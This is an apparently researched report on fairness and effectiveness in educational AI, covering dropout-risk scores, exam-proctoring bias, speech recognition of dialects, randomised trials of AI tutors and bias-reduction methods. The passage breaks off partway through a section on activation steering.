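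They then fitted many decision trees to these records. A decision tree sorts students with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a student missed more than 20 days of school, and calculates what share of each group graduated. The model combines the trees' results into one score for each new student. A score of 60 means that about 60% of similar students in earlier years graduated on time, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*.

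Wisconsin turned the scores into three labels. A student was high-risk if the score was below 78.5 even after adding a margin of error, usually about 3 points, and low-risk if it was above 78.5 even after subtracting the margin. Everyone else was moderate-risk. About 11% of students got the high-risk label each year.

Developers must wait years to see who graduates, so they train the model on old cases. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on students who had been in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016. If a school had improved since then, its students' scores would not yet reflect the improvement.

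### How accurate was Wisconsin's system?

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the risk scores that the state's dropout prediction system gave about 215,000 eighth graders with whether they later graduated on time. Nearly 97% of low-risk students did, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and just under 70% of high-risk students. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reports that the system was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time, and wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White students.

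The two accounts of overall accuracy are compatible. The high-risk label meant that a student's chance of graduating was below 78.5%, so many flagged students would have graduated even if every score had been right. But a teacher can easily read a red mark beside a name as a forecast of failure, and educators told The Markup that they had received little training in how the system worked. The label also missed roughly half to two-thirds of the students who did not graduate on time, by a rough calculation from the published figures.

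Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores generally underestimated students' chances of graduating, especially for White students. Among students whose real chance of graduating was 80%, White students had scores of around 35 and non-White students around 60. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore help White students before non-White students who were equally likely to drop out. It would also help students with disabilities and those from low-income families later than equally at-risk classmates.

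This seems to contradict The Markup's finding that the system made more errors about Black and Hispanic students. The findings probably differ because The Markup calculated the false positive rate, which here is the share of graduates whom the system had flagged. In Wisconsin, 94% of White students graduated on time, compared with 82% of Hispanic and 71% of Black students. A larger share of Black and Hispanic students therefore falls below any given cut-off, including many who will graduate. The system could flag too many Black graduates and still put Black students too far down the list.

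### Did the flags help anyone?

To find out whether the labels changed anything, Perdomo and colleagues compared students who scored just below a cut-off with students who scored just above it. The two groups were practically the same, but those below the cut-off got a more serious label. Any difference in their graduation rates is therefore probably due to the label and whatever the school did about it.

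Students labelled high-risk rather than moderate-risk were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6 points, so the true effect could be zero or quite large. The Markup, which saw the findings before publication, reported that the system had no effect on high-risk students, but the data don't establish that. The comparison also covers only students near the cut-off, so it doesn't show whether a flag helped those with the very lowest scores.

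A label can help only if the school does something useful with it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that Wisconsin's schools had no set guidance on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what the schools did. One superintendent told The Markup that the state "just handed us the data". Middle schools in Racine once used the scores to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom.

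Better-controlled studies from elsewhere also show modest effects. In a randomised trial in 73 schools in the American Midwest, early warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence after a year. Perdomo and colleagues say the trial found no other effects, but *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) says the systems also reduced course failure.

Even a system that flags the right students can widen the gap between rich and poor. Education Week (2024) describes a study by Yusuf Canbolat of a system used in a large urban district. The system correctly identified students with severe attendance problems, but attendance improved only among those from high-income families. Perhaps a call from school helps more when the family has a car or a parent with flexible working hours.

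The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction paused its system in October 2023, saying it wanted to explore data tools that better met schools' current needs.

### Errors in college-success models

Colleges use similar models to decide whom to admit or support. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023), in *Inside the Black Box*, built several from a national survey that followed Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002. The models used 27 common predictors, such as grades, family income and race, to predict whether students at four-year colleges would earn a bachelor's degree. The table shows the errors of one typical model.

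| | White | Asian | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates whom the model expected to fail | 12% | 6% | 19% | 21% |
| Non-graduates whom the model expected to succeed | 65% | 73% | 33% | 28% |

Combining the error rates with the share of each group that graduated shows that this model was right about 73% to 76% of the time for all four groups, although Gándara and colleagues describe the models as less accurate for Black and Hispanic students. The model was more likely to wrongly predict that Black and Hispanic students would not graduate, and that White and Asian students would.

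If a college used these predictions for admissions, it would turn away more Black and Hispanic applicants who would have graduated. If it used them to offer tutoring, it would overlook about two thirds of the White students who needed help and only a third of the Black students who did. Some Black and Hispanic students would still get an unnecessary warning that they were likely to fail.

These students started college two decades ago, but a newer test shows the same pattern. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used 168,550 records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. They could not test the commercial model that the college used, so they built a similar one, which used information available at enrolment to predict whether students would complete their programme in the allowed time.

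| | Successful students wrongly flagged | Unsuccessful students missed |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 8% | 44% |
| International | 2% | 56% |
| Men | 7% | 41% |
| Women | 3% | 56% |
| Under 25 | 6% | 43% |
| Over 35 | 3% | 67% |

International students, women and older students succeeded more often than their counterparts. The model rarely flagged students in these groups by mistake, but it missed most of those who would not finish. An international student struggling in a third language might get no call from an adviser because earlier international students had done well.

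Another problem is that the college counted students as unsuccessful whether they transferred to a university, ran out of money or failed every course. A model can predict this outcome accurately without identifying who needs academic help.

Delikoura and colleagues describe an audit of three models that continually update a learner's dropout risk during an online session. All three were biased on measures that covered gender, first language, parents' education and reading habits at home.

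### Why a score cannot be fair in every way

Some of these gaps would appear even if the data were perfect and the developer had no prejudice. A risk score is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the students given a 60% risk of dropping out do drop out. When two groups drop out at different rates, an imperfect score that is equally well calibrated for both must make different errors for each group.

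Suppose groups A and B each have 100 students, and 40 students in group A and 20 in group B will drop out. The model gives each student either a high score (a 60% risk) or a low score (a 10% risk). Both scores are exactly right for both groups, so 60 students in group A and 20 in group B must have the high score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, drop out | 36 | 12 |
| High score, stay | 24 | 8 |
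| Low score, drop out | 4 | 8 |
| Low score, stay | 36 | 72 |
| **False positive rate** | 24 of 60 = **40%** | 8 of 80 = **10%** |
| **False negative rate** | 4 of 40 = **10%** | 8 of 20 = **40%** |

The false negative rate is the share of dropouts the model fails to flag. The model is four times as likely to wrongly flag a student who will stay if that student is in group A rather than group B, and four times as likely to miss a future dropout in group B as one in group A.

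Now suppose the school requires equal error rates, with a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 20% for both groups. A flag then predicts dropout less reliably in group B than in group A. In group A, the model flags 32 of the 40 future dropouts and 12 of the 60 others, so 73% of flagged students will drop out. In group B, it flags 16 of the 20 future dropouts and 16 of the 80 others, so 50% of flagged students will drop out.

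No clever adjustment can avoid this. If p is the share of a group that drops out, v the share of flagged students who drop out, and m the false negative rate, then

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m).

If v and m are the same for both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too. The exceptions, such as a model whose flags are never wrong, are of little practical use. McConvey and colleagues credit the general proofs to Kleinberg and colleagues and to Chouldechova.

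The conflict explains much of the pattern in the Ontario results, where about 84% of international students succeeded, compared with 66% of domestic students. It does not explain why Wisconsin's scores were better calibrated for some groups than for others, and no mathematical limit prevented a developer from correcting that.

### What a school has to choose

A school that uses risk scores has to decide which kind of inequality it will accept. If flagged students get free tutoring, it should try to equalise false negative rates across groups, but if they may be placed in a separate classroom, as in Racine, false positives matter more. Calibration matters most when counsellors compare students from different groups, because they need a given score to indicate the same risk in every group.

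Equal error rates usually require a different cut-off for each group. Some students with the same score would then be treated differently because of their race or sex. Many parents would consider this unfair, and it may be illegal.

Forcing one measure to be equal across groups can also make the system useless. In one method, McConvey and colleagues set separate cut-offs so that the model would flag about half of every group, but the college's advisers could realistically contact only about 8% to 25% of students. The model also wrongly flagged 37% of successful domestic students and 50% of successful international students, up from 8% and 2%.

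Another method tried to make the model equally good at recognising successful students of each gender. It nearly stopped the model from wrongly flagging successful students, but mostly because the model flagged far fewer students overall. A dashboard that tracked only how well the model recognised successful students would show an improvement, even though the share of unsuccessful students it missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men.

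Schools can reduce the conflict by improving their predictions, for example by waiting for the first few weeks' marks. But many colleges buy their models and cannot see or change how the models work. These colleges can adjust the scores, but not the definition of success or the information the model uses.

### Does leaving out race or income help?

The simplest response to an unfair predictor is to remove students' race or family income from its inputs. Students in Wisconsin were surprised and worried to learn that the state's system used race, and a label that depends on race is hard to justify to the student who gets it. The usual objection to removing these inputs is that other data reveal much the same information. A postcode can indicate race and income, and a first language can indicate where a family comes from.

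Studies of college prediction models suggest that leaving out demographic information changes little. Gándara and colleagues cite research by Yu and colleagues at a large American university, where racial gaps in dropout predictions largely remained with or without this information. Including it made the predictions slightly fairer and did not change their accuracy. In Virginia's community colleges, Bird and colleagues found that leaving it out changed accuracy by less than 1%.

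Leaving out race made more difference in a medical example. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) reports on models that predict whether patients will stay in treatment for opioid addiction. When race was removed from one model's data, its false positive rate fell from 57% to 47% for Black patients and rose from 30% to 32% for White patients. The gap shrank from 27 to 16 percentage points, with almost no loss of accuracy. The other patient data may have revealed less about race than school records do, so the result might not carry over to education. Still, it shows that developers should test a model both with and without race.

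Whether a smaller gap is an improvement depends on how the score is used. Suppose Black students graduate less often than White students with the same marks and attendance, perhaps because they have less money for emergencies. A model that doesn't use race gives both groups the same score, so it underestimates the risk for Black students and overestimates it for White students. That would help Black students if the college uses the score for admissions, but hurt them if it uses the score to decide who gets a grant.

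Perdomo and colleagues propose a more radical change: to stop scoring individual students and send help to schools instead. Once they knew which school a Wisconsin student attended, adding race, sex and test scores did little to improve predictions of who would graduate. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. They calculate that choosing students by school and district alone would raise graduation rates as much as the individual scores did, assuming the help works about equally well for everyone who is not already very likely to graduate.

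Targeting help by school instead of by student does not remove race and income from the decision, because Wisconsin's schools are so segregated that the school a student attends is closely related to both. But no student gets a personal label, and a struggling school gets resources that all its students can use. The drawback is that at-risk students in successful schools would be overlooked. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against applying the result to places with a very different population, such as New York City.

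A school needs demographic records to check a model's results, even if it leaves that information out of the model. In Ontario, only 47% of students had a recorded answer about whether they were the first in their family to attend college, so McConvey and colleagues could not test whether the model was fair to first-generation students.

### Exam software that watches students

Online exam software records students through their webcams and flags behaviour that might indicate cheating, such as looking away or leaving the frame. It first has to find the student's face. If it is worse at detecting faces with dark skin, it may report that students with dark skin have left the frame when they are still sitting in front of the camera.

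*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022) gives the most detailed figures. Researchers at the University of Louisville examined the reports that Respondus Monitor, a widely used proctoring program, produced on 357 students in four large science courses in autumn 2020. They classified each student's skin tone from a photograph taken at the start of the exam.

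| Average per exam | Darker skin | Medium skin | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 41 | 187 | 129 |
| Flags of any kind | 6.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Flags for a missing face | 4.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Share of exam with face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

The researchers then watched the 298 videos that were still available, to see whether students' behaviour explained the difference. They saw possible cheating in only 12, with no significant difference between groups, and none of the 12 students was Black. The software had given eight of the 12 its lowest priority for review. An instructor who watched only the high-priority videos would therefore have spent more time on darker-skinned students and missed most of the possible cheating.

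This was not a controlled experiment, and lighting may have contributed to the gap. Students with medium or darker skin were somewhat more likely to sit with a light behind or beside them. The researchers thought this difference was too small to explain the results, but backlighting could affect the detection of darker faces more than lighter ones. Separating the two causes would require recording students with different skin tones under the same lighting.

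The researchers also conclude that the software was most biased against women with darker skin, but this is less certain. The software detected their faces 78% of the time, compared with 81% for men with darker skin, and there were only 24 of these women and 17 of these men. With so few men, even a substantial bias against them could have been statistically insignificant.

These results cannot show whether Respondus has improved its software since 2020. *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025) found that proctors, the people who supervise remote exams, were less likely to report rule violations by test takers of a similar nationality to their own than by others, so having a person check the flags does not guarantee fairness. Gender and age had no apparent effect. Decisions based on AI signals seemed less prone to this favouritism than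 decisions based on human judgement alone, though Belzak and colleagues say this needs more research.

### Exam rules and disability

When monitoring software fails disabled students, the cause is often its rules about which behavior to flag. A program that flags unusual movement may flag an autistic student who rocks to stay calm, even if it detects the student's face perfectly. A program that flags leaving the room may also flag students who need to leave for medical reasons.

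Ohio State University warns instructors that Honorlock, another exam-monitoring program, may flag behaviour that a student's approved accommodations allow, and tells them to review the whole video before deciding whether the student broke a rule. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Honorlock* lists exam rules that can conflict with students' needs. These include bans on talking, when a student needs to read questions aloud, bans on headphones, when a student needs them for a screen reader, and rules to clear the desk, when a student needs medication or a medical device.

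It is hard to say how often this leads to a false flag, because most of the evidence is students' own accounts. Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams*, interviewed 16 American students who had official exam accommodations. Many feared that the software would misinterpret their behaviour. Watching their own movements distracted them from the exam, which made them more anxious and, they worried, made them look more suspicious. The software can therefore harm students even if it never flags them. But 16 interviews cannot show how common this harm is, and 12 of the students reported anxiety or stress about tests in general.

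A useful next study would compare flag rates for students with and without accommodations, then check the videos for real violations, as the Louisville researchers did for skin tone. It would need to analyze disabilities separately, since a student with low vision and one with an anxiety disorder are likely to trigger different rules.

### Software that listens to students

Reading tutors listen to a child read aloud and mark the words that seem wrong. Language tutors use speech recognition to hold conversations or correct pronunciation. The standard measure of recognition is

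word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken.

If a student says 100 words and the program gets eight wrong, misses three and adds one, the rate is 12%.

Users can correct a dictation program's errors, but in a reading test such errors change the child's score. Suppose two children each read a 100-word passage and misread four words. The program wrongly marks 3% of the first child's correct words as errors, and 12% of the second child's. The first child scores about 93 and the second about 84, although they read equally well. If the school gives extra lessons to everyone who scores below 90, only the second child gets them.

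General-purpose speech recognition has been less accurate for speakers of African American English (AAE). *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) cites a study by Koenecke and colleagues in which five major systems had a significantly higher average word error rate for AAE speakers than for white Americans. Other research found more errors around the habitual "be" and in words that end in two consonants. Many AAE speakers drop the last consonant, so "cold" sounds like "coal". An automated reading tutor that does not account for this pattern could mark a child wrong for reading the word correctly in their own dialect.

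Children's speech is harder to recognise than adults' speech, whatever their dialect. *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026) explains that differences in children's voices and pronunciation often reduce accuracy. The paper covers Bambara, a West African language with few recordings to learn from, while most earlier research on children's speech covers languages with far more data. If a child speaks AAE or is learning English as a second language, both their age and their dialect or accent could reduce accuracy, but an average for all children would hide this.

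Researchers are training newer systems on more suitable speech. *KIRA* (2026) describes a reading test that uses models fine-tuned on children's voices and can recognise individual speech sounds as well as whole words. This fine-tuning should improve recognition of children's speech in general, but not necessarily for every group, because recordings of children can still include very little AAE or second-language speech.

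Little public evidence shows whether tools already in classrooms fail some groups more often. According to *KIRA*, companies have introduced AI reading assessment on a large scale without disclosing how their speech recognition models work, how they were trained or how well they perform on standard tests. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether newer commercial tutors have closed the gaps. A school could run a basic check by having teachers score a sample of recordings from each group of students and comparing the teachers' marks with the program's. The teachers would first have to agree which differences in pronunciation count as reading errors.

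How a speech tool should treat a second-language speaker's accent depends on what the tool is for. A pronunciation tutor should detect an accent that makes a word hard to understand, while a reading tutor should accept a correctly read word in any accent. If a company uses the same recogniser for both, the sensitivity to accent that the pronunciation tutor needs can bias the reading tutor against second-language speakers.

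## Do AI tools narrow or widen gaps in learning?

Finding out whether AI tools narrow or widen gaps between students requires measuring what each group learns, ideally in a randomised trial, where chance decides who gets the tool. Such trials are rare. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, searched more than 800 papers collected by October 2025 and found only 20 with strong causal evidence. They describe effects on equity as largely unexamined. Several larger trials have appeared since.

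### Two opposed predictions

The optimistic prediction is that AI tools will narrow gaps in learning by giving more students access to tutoring. One-to-one tutoring works well, but most families and school systems cannot afford it. A chatbot is cheap, available at any hour, and will explain the same point repeatedly. Students with nobody to ask should gain the most, because another source of help adds little for those who already have a tutor or a well-educated parent.

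Pessimists predict that the same chatbot will help a student more if they have a laptop, a fast connection, a paid subscription and good English. Matjie, Nethavhani and Matlakala argue in *AI and the digital divide in education* that equal access would not be enough, because tools designed mainly for English and other major languages suit some learners badly. Many other languages also cost more to process.

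Study habits may matter as much as equipment. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) use the term "judgement burden" for the work of deciding whether an AI explanation is correct and fits the course. Students who know the least about a subject are the least able to do this. Free online courses are a discouraging precedent because the people who enrolled in and completed them came disproportionately from richer neighbourhoods.

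AI tools could both narrow and widen gaps in learning, depending on which students are compared. A chatbot could narrow the gap between a student who has a private tutor and one who does not, while widening the gap between two students who rely on the chatbot.

### Who uses AI to study?

In some rich countries, most students already use AI. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 84% of US high school students (2024–25) and 88% of full-time UK undergraduates (December 2024) used generative AI for their studies. Pew's lower figure for American teenagers includes younger students and counts only chatbot use.

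Income still makes a difference, as the PISA results showed. *Barriers to AI adoption for women in higher education* (Kalim, Kanwar et al., 2025) cites research suggesting that women use chatbots less often than men and for fewer purposes. This 2024 research also found that women approach AI more critically, which could help them learn more from it. The difference in use may have changed since then.

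### Early trials in the United States and Nigeria

One of the first large trials, in 2024, randomly assigned human maths tutors to receive advice from an AI tool, Tutor CoPilot, during their sessions. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) report in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* that students whose tutors received the advice were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. Fesler and colleagues report that AI support can be particularly effective for tutors with less experience or lower ratings. Such support could narrow gaps if disadvantaged students tend to get weaker tutors, and it doesn't require students to be skilled with AI.

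De Simone and colleagues ran a trial for the World Bank in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. They invited first-year senior secondary students, mostly about 15 years old, from nine public schools, and chose by lottery among those interested. The students chosen could attend twelve 90-minute English sessions after school. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4, while a teacher gave them an opening prompt and kept them on task. Interested students who weren't chosen got no extra lessons.

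The lottery winners scored 0.31 standard deviations (SD) higher on a final test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.24 SD higher on English alone. These are large gains, since the median education programme tested in poorer countries raises scores by about 0.10 SD. However, the trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of up to 18 extra hours of supervised English.

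### How an average gain can hide a wider gap

De Simone and colleagues also tested whether the benefit depended on students' marks before the programme. The gain was 0.15 SD larger for each SD that a student's earlier exam mark was above average. The table uses their estimates to predict final scores for three students at the same school. Scores are measured in SDs from the score of an average student who did not get the programme.

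| Earlier exam mark | Without the programme | With the programme | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD below average | −0.39 | −0.23 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1 SD above average | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| **Gap between strongest and weakest** | **0.79** | **1.09** | |

All three students gain, but the strongest gains almost three times as much as the weakest, a difference that the average of 0.31 would hide if reported alone. The gap between the two grows by 0.30 SD, or more than a third. The size of this increase is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.58 SD, so the gap may hardly have widened at all.

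Stronger students came to slightly more sessions, but by a rough calculation this would add only about 0.01 SD to their gain for each SD in earlier marks, which is too little to explain the difference. They may have understood Copilot's English better or asked it better questions.

Students from better-off homes also gained more. The effect rose by 0.11 SD for each point on an index of household goods, internet access, study space and parents' education. De Simone and colleagues suggest that some of the poorer students gained less because they had hardly used a computer before.

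Girls gained about 0.38 SD and boys gained nothing, but the difference may have less to do with sex than with one of the schools. More than three quarters of the students were girls, and the sample included a girls-only school whose students had done worse than others before the programme.

### Trials in which weaker students gained more

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same chatbot, which held back answers until they had made an effort. Half worked through a fixed series of problems, from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose each problem's difficulty, using their attempts and chatbot conversations to estimate how much they had learned.

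In a study of 770 students, the algorithm raised scores on a final written exam, taken without AI, by 0.15 SD. Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students with some Python experience gained almost nothing. The gain was 0.17 SD at less selective schools and 0.04 SD at more selective ones. A fixed series of problems suits the middle of the class, so beginners have more to gain from problems at the right level.

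Both halves of the trial had access to AI, so the trial tests the choice of problems, not the effect of access. By a rough calculation from the published p-values, chance could explain the difference between beginners and experienced students, and could even more easily explain the difference between types of school.

Dang and Nguyen found a similar pattern in a first-year economics course at a UK university, though their study was not randomised. In 2024–25, the lecturer used AI to make podcasts, quizzes and answers to common questions for the second half of the course, and a teaching assistant checked them all. Dang and Nguyen measured how students' exam marks differed between the two halves, then compared this with the difference for the previous year's students, who had no such materials.

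The materials were associated with an average gain of 2.3 marks out of 50, about three quarters of which came from the bottom fifth of marks. That implies a gain of nearly 9 marks in the bottom fifth, a lot for optional podcasts and quizzes. Some of it may be due to unusually weak results the year before, because the average gain is less certain when the lowest marks from that year are excluded. Students may also have moved revision time from the first half of the course to the second. The share of marks below 60% fell by about 25 percentage points, and this result is more robust.

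Dang and Nguyen argue that weaker students benefit when someone else judges the AI's answers for them. The Nigerian trial only partly fits this argument. Teachers supplied opening prompts and supervised every session, but students then talked freely with the chatbot and had to judge its answers themselves.

### Small, unclear and negative effects

In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) tested Medly, an AI tutor for science exams, in English secondary schools. For four weeks, some students spent half an hour a week on a Medly activity, while others spent the same time revising the same topic in any other way they liked. The Medly group scored 0.33 SD higher. The gain was 0.28 SD for disadvantaged students, identified by their eligibility for free school meals, and 0.35 SD for the rest.

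The two groups appear to have benefited equally, but the trial was too small to establish this. The average effect was 2.6 marks out of 35, and the confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from −2.3 to 3.4 marks, so one group could have gained far more than the other. Nearly a third of the students also missed the final test.

Access to an AI tutor can lower some students' grades. Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland, reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. In sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation on the course website by 0.90 SD. The estimated drop in grades was larger for students who were the first in their family to go to college. Across all courses, the average drop was 0.29 SD and only weakly significant.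 Still, the results suggest that a new tutor can displace activities that were working, and that this may do the most harm to students with the least support at home.

Another possibility is that students barely use the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, for two years in remedial maths sessions at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The optimistic prediction is about struggling students like these. Their scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 SD, similar to the gain from Khan Academy's exercises without AI. Nearly all of them tried the tutor, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

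Younger children used AI even less in the two trials described in *Access is Not Enough* (2026). Nearly half of those told to use an AI reading and writing platform on their own never did, although their schools had set aside time for it. Having a human tutor sit with the children and encourage them increased use by only one to four minutes a week.

### Better performance or more learning?

AI can narrow a gap in performance without narrowing the gap in knowledge. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 1,174 adults worked on a business problem. Those with higher education did 0.55 SD better than the others without AI, but only 0.14 SD better with it. The smaller gap is in the quality of work done with AI, and education still affected how well people worked without it. A teacher who sees only homework done with AI could therefore conclude that a gap had closed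 when an exam taken without AI would show it unchanged.

How students use AI seems to affect what they remember. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates write an essay on an unfamiliar topic with or without AI, then tested them without AI. Students who had used AI did better at first. A week later, the gain remained among those who had used it as a tutor but had faded among those who had let it write for them.

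Better-prepared students may be more likely to use AI productively. Yi and colleagues gave 212 university students access to GPT while they studied Python or game theory for about 100 minutes. In game theory, students were 17 percentage points more likely to use AI actively for each step up in their university's ranking, on a three-step scale. Active use meant trying a problem first, checking the AI's answers or correcting its mistakes.

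Students who used AI actively did better in the exam, where AI was not allowed, while those who mostly copied answers gained little or nothing. Yi and colleagues did not assign these habits at random, so the active users might have done better anyway. Students with stronger backgrounds also gained more from access to AI in both courses, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

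Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, reached a different conclusion about background. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to teach themselves about LLMs for three days, using either the free version of ChatGPT or any resource except an LLM. The ChatGPT group did better on average. Neither students' grades nor their prior knowledge significantly changed the benefit, but skill in prompting an LLM and checking its answers did. Beginners gained most if they had this skill and much less if they did not.

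This suggests that skill with AI could become a new source of inequality, but the evidence is weak. The paper describes the measure of skill in one place as students' own assessment and in another as inferred from their behaviour. The students were also learning about LLMs, so those who used them well may already have understood some of the material. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with nine from the group with it.

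### Students the trials leave out

The students who might be furthest behind rarely take part in these studies. De Simone and colleagues chose schools with computer labs, all in one city, so students in rural schools or schools without computers could not join. About half of the eligible students expressed interest, and 43% of those in the lottery did not take the final test. The students in Taipei were all volunteers too, as The Hechinger Report notes, and Chung and colleagues left out those who dropped out of the course. Yi and colleagues admitted only students who already knew the necessary maths or programming.

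The trials described here also don't report results by first language or disability, although the audits of graders and tutors found some of their clearest differences between those groups. None of the trials gave some students a paid model and others a free one. Two main parts of the pessimistic prediction therefore remain untested: that students learn more from AI when their English is stronger, and that they learn more when the model is better.

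## What reduces these biases?

Developers can try to remove bias from a tool by changing its training data, the model itself or the instructions it gets, and schools can have teachers check the output. All these approaches have had some success in tests, but few of the tests took place in schools.

### Adding essays written by a model

If an essay scorer was trained on few essays from some groups, one remedy is to collect more. This is slow and expensive, so researchers at ETS have tried having an LLM write them.

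*On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* (Badola, Zhang and Li, 2026) gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o five student essays at a time, all from one racial or ethnic group and all with the same mark. The LLM had to guess the group, then write new essays in the same style that would earn the same mark. The LLMs guessed correctly for only about a third of the roughly 10,500 usable essays they produced, compared with the fifth or so expected from random guessing among the five groups. GPT-4 tended to guess "Asian" and GPT-4o tended to guess "White", whichever group had written the examples.

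The researchers then trained a small scoring model on 10,875 student essays, either alone or with extra essays for every group except White students. The table shows how far, in standard deviations (SD), the model's average mark was above the human average on 2,000 other essays. The last column is the difference between the most and least favoured groups.

| Extra essays | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White | Largest difference |
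|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, right guess | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, wrong guess | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o, right guess | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o, wrong guess | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The extra essays moved every group's average closer to the human average, and Badola and colleagues conclude that they can reduce bias even when the LLM misjudges the writer's race. But the original scorer's main fault was that it marked everyone, including White students, about 0.15 SD too high. The differences between groups were already tiny, and the extra essays did not reduce them. GPT-4o's essays roughly doubled them. Subtracting the same small amount from every mark would have corrected the leniency without the extra essays.

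This makes the result about race less surprising, because an essay can make a scorer stricter overall without resembling a Hispanic student's writing. The sets with wrong guesses were also more than twice as large as those with right guesses, so the two are hard to compare.

A related ETS study, *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses* (Zhang, Badola and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence that adding AI-written essays to the training data can narrow a gap between groups. The researchers trained a separate scorer for each of seven essay topics and removed any overall difference between machine and human marks before comparing groups. Scorers trained only on student essays tended to mark Asian American and Pacific Islander students too generously. Adding essays written by GPT-4 or GPT-4o reduced this advantage on all seven topics. On a topic about driverless cars,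 it fell from more than 0.2 standard deviations to about 0.1. The test for each topic included only 15 to 43 of these students, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The original scorer seems to have given credit for words from the question, such as "driverless", which these students may have used more often. It gave a 3 to one essay with no coherent argument, which a human rater had given a 1. After training with the extra essays, the scorer relied less on such words.

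The extra essays can also make a scorer less accurate. On one topic, GPT-4o's essays reduced the scorer's agreement with human raters from a kappa of 0.77 to 0.61, while GPT-4's essays raised it slightly. Nobody had marked the artificial essays, and the researchers assumed that an essay requested at level 2 deserved a 2. Scorers trained on student work often gave different scores, especially to GPT-4's essays. Human raters could check the labels, though that would reduce the savings.

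*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) reports a similar method for scoring short science answers by English language learners (ELLs), whose high-scoring answers are scarce. Adding artificial answers reduced the gaps between groups about as much as adding real ones, without lowering the scorer's overall accuracy. The method has not yet been tested on long essays.

### Training a model to ignore the group

Another approach, adversarial training, changes what the model learns from the data. A second model is trained to predict a student's group from the first model's internal numbers, and the first model is penalised when the prediction is correct. The first model therefore learns to keep information about the group out of those numbers, but it may also lose information that it needs for its main task.

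*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) tested penalties meant to reduce the gap between groups in models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. A tutor can use these predictions to choose problems. Weak penalties had no effect beyond chance. With the strongest penalty, one model's gap almost disappeared, but the reduction was not statistically significant, and the model's AUC fell from 0.839 to 0.711. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

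*Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (2026) pairs essays of similar quality by second-language and native writers and trains the scorer to represent them alike. The scorer can then ignore typical second-language features and score essays on their quality. This reduced the scoring gap for highly proficient writers by 40% and raised agreement with human marks from a kappa of 0.728 to 0.756. It worked better than adversarial training, which reduced the gap by 31% but made the scorer much less accurate. If the essays are matched using human marks, any bias in those marks will carry over to the scorer.

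### Steering a model towards a dialect

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. An LLM processes text in a series of layers, each producing a long list of numbers called activations. Developers can shift these numbers in a chosen direction while the model is running.

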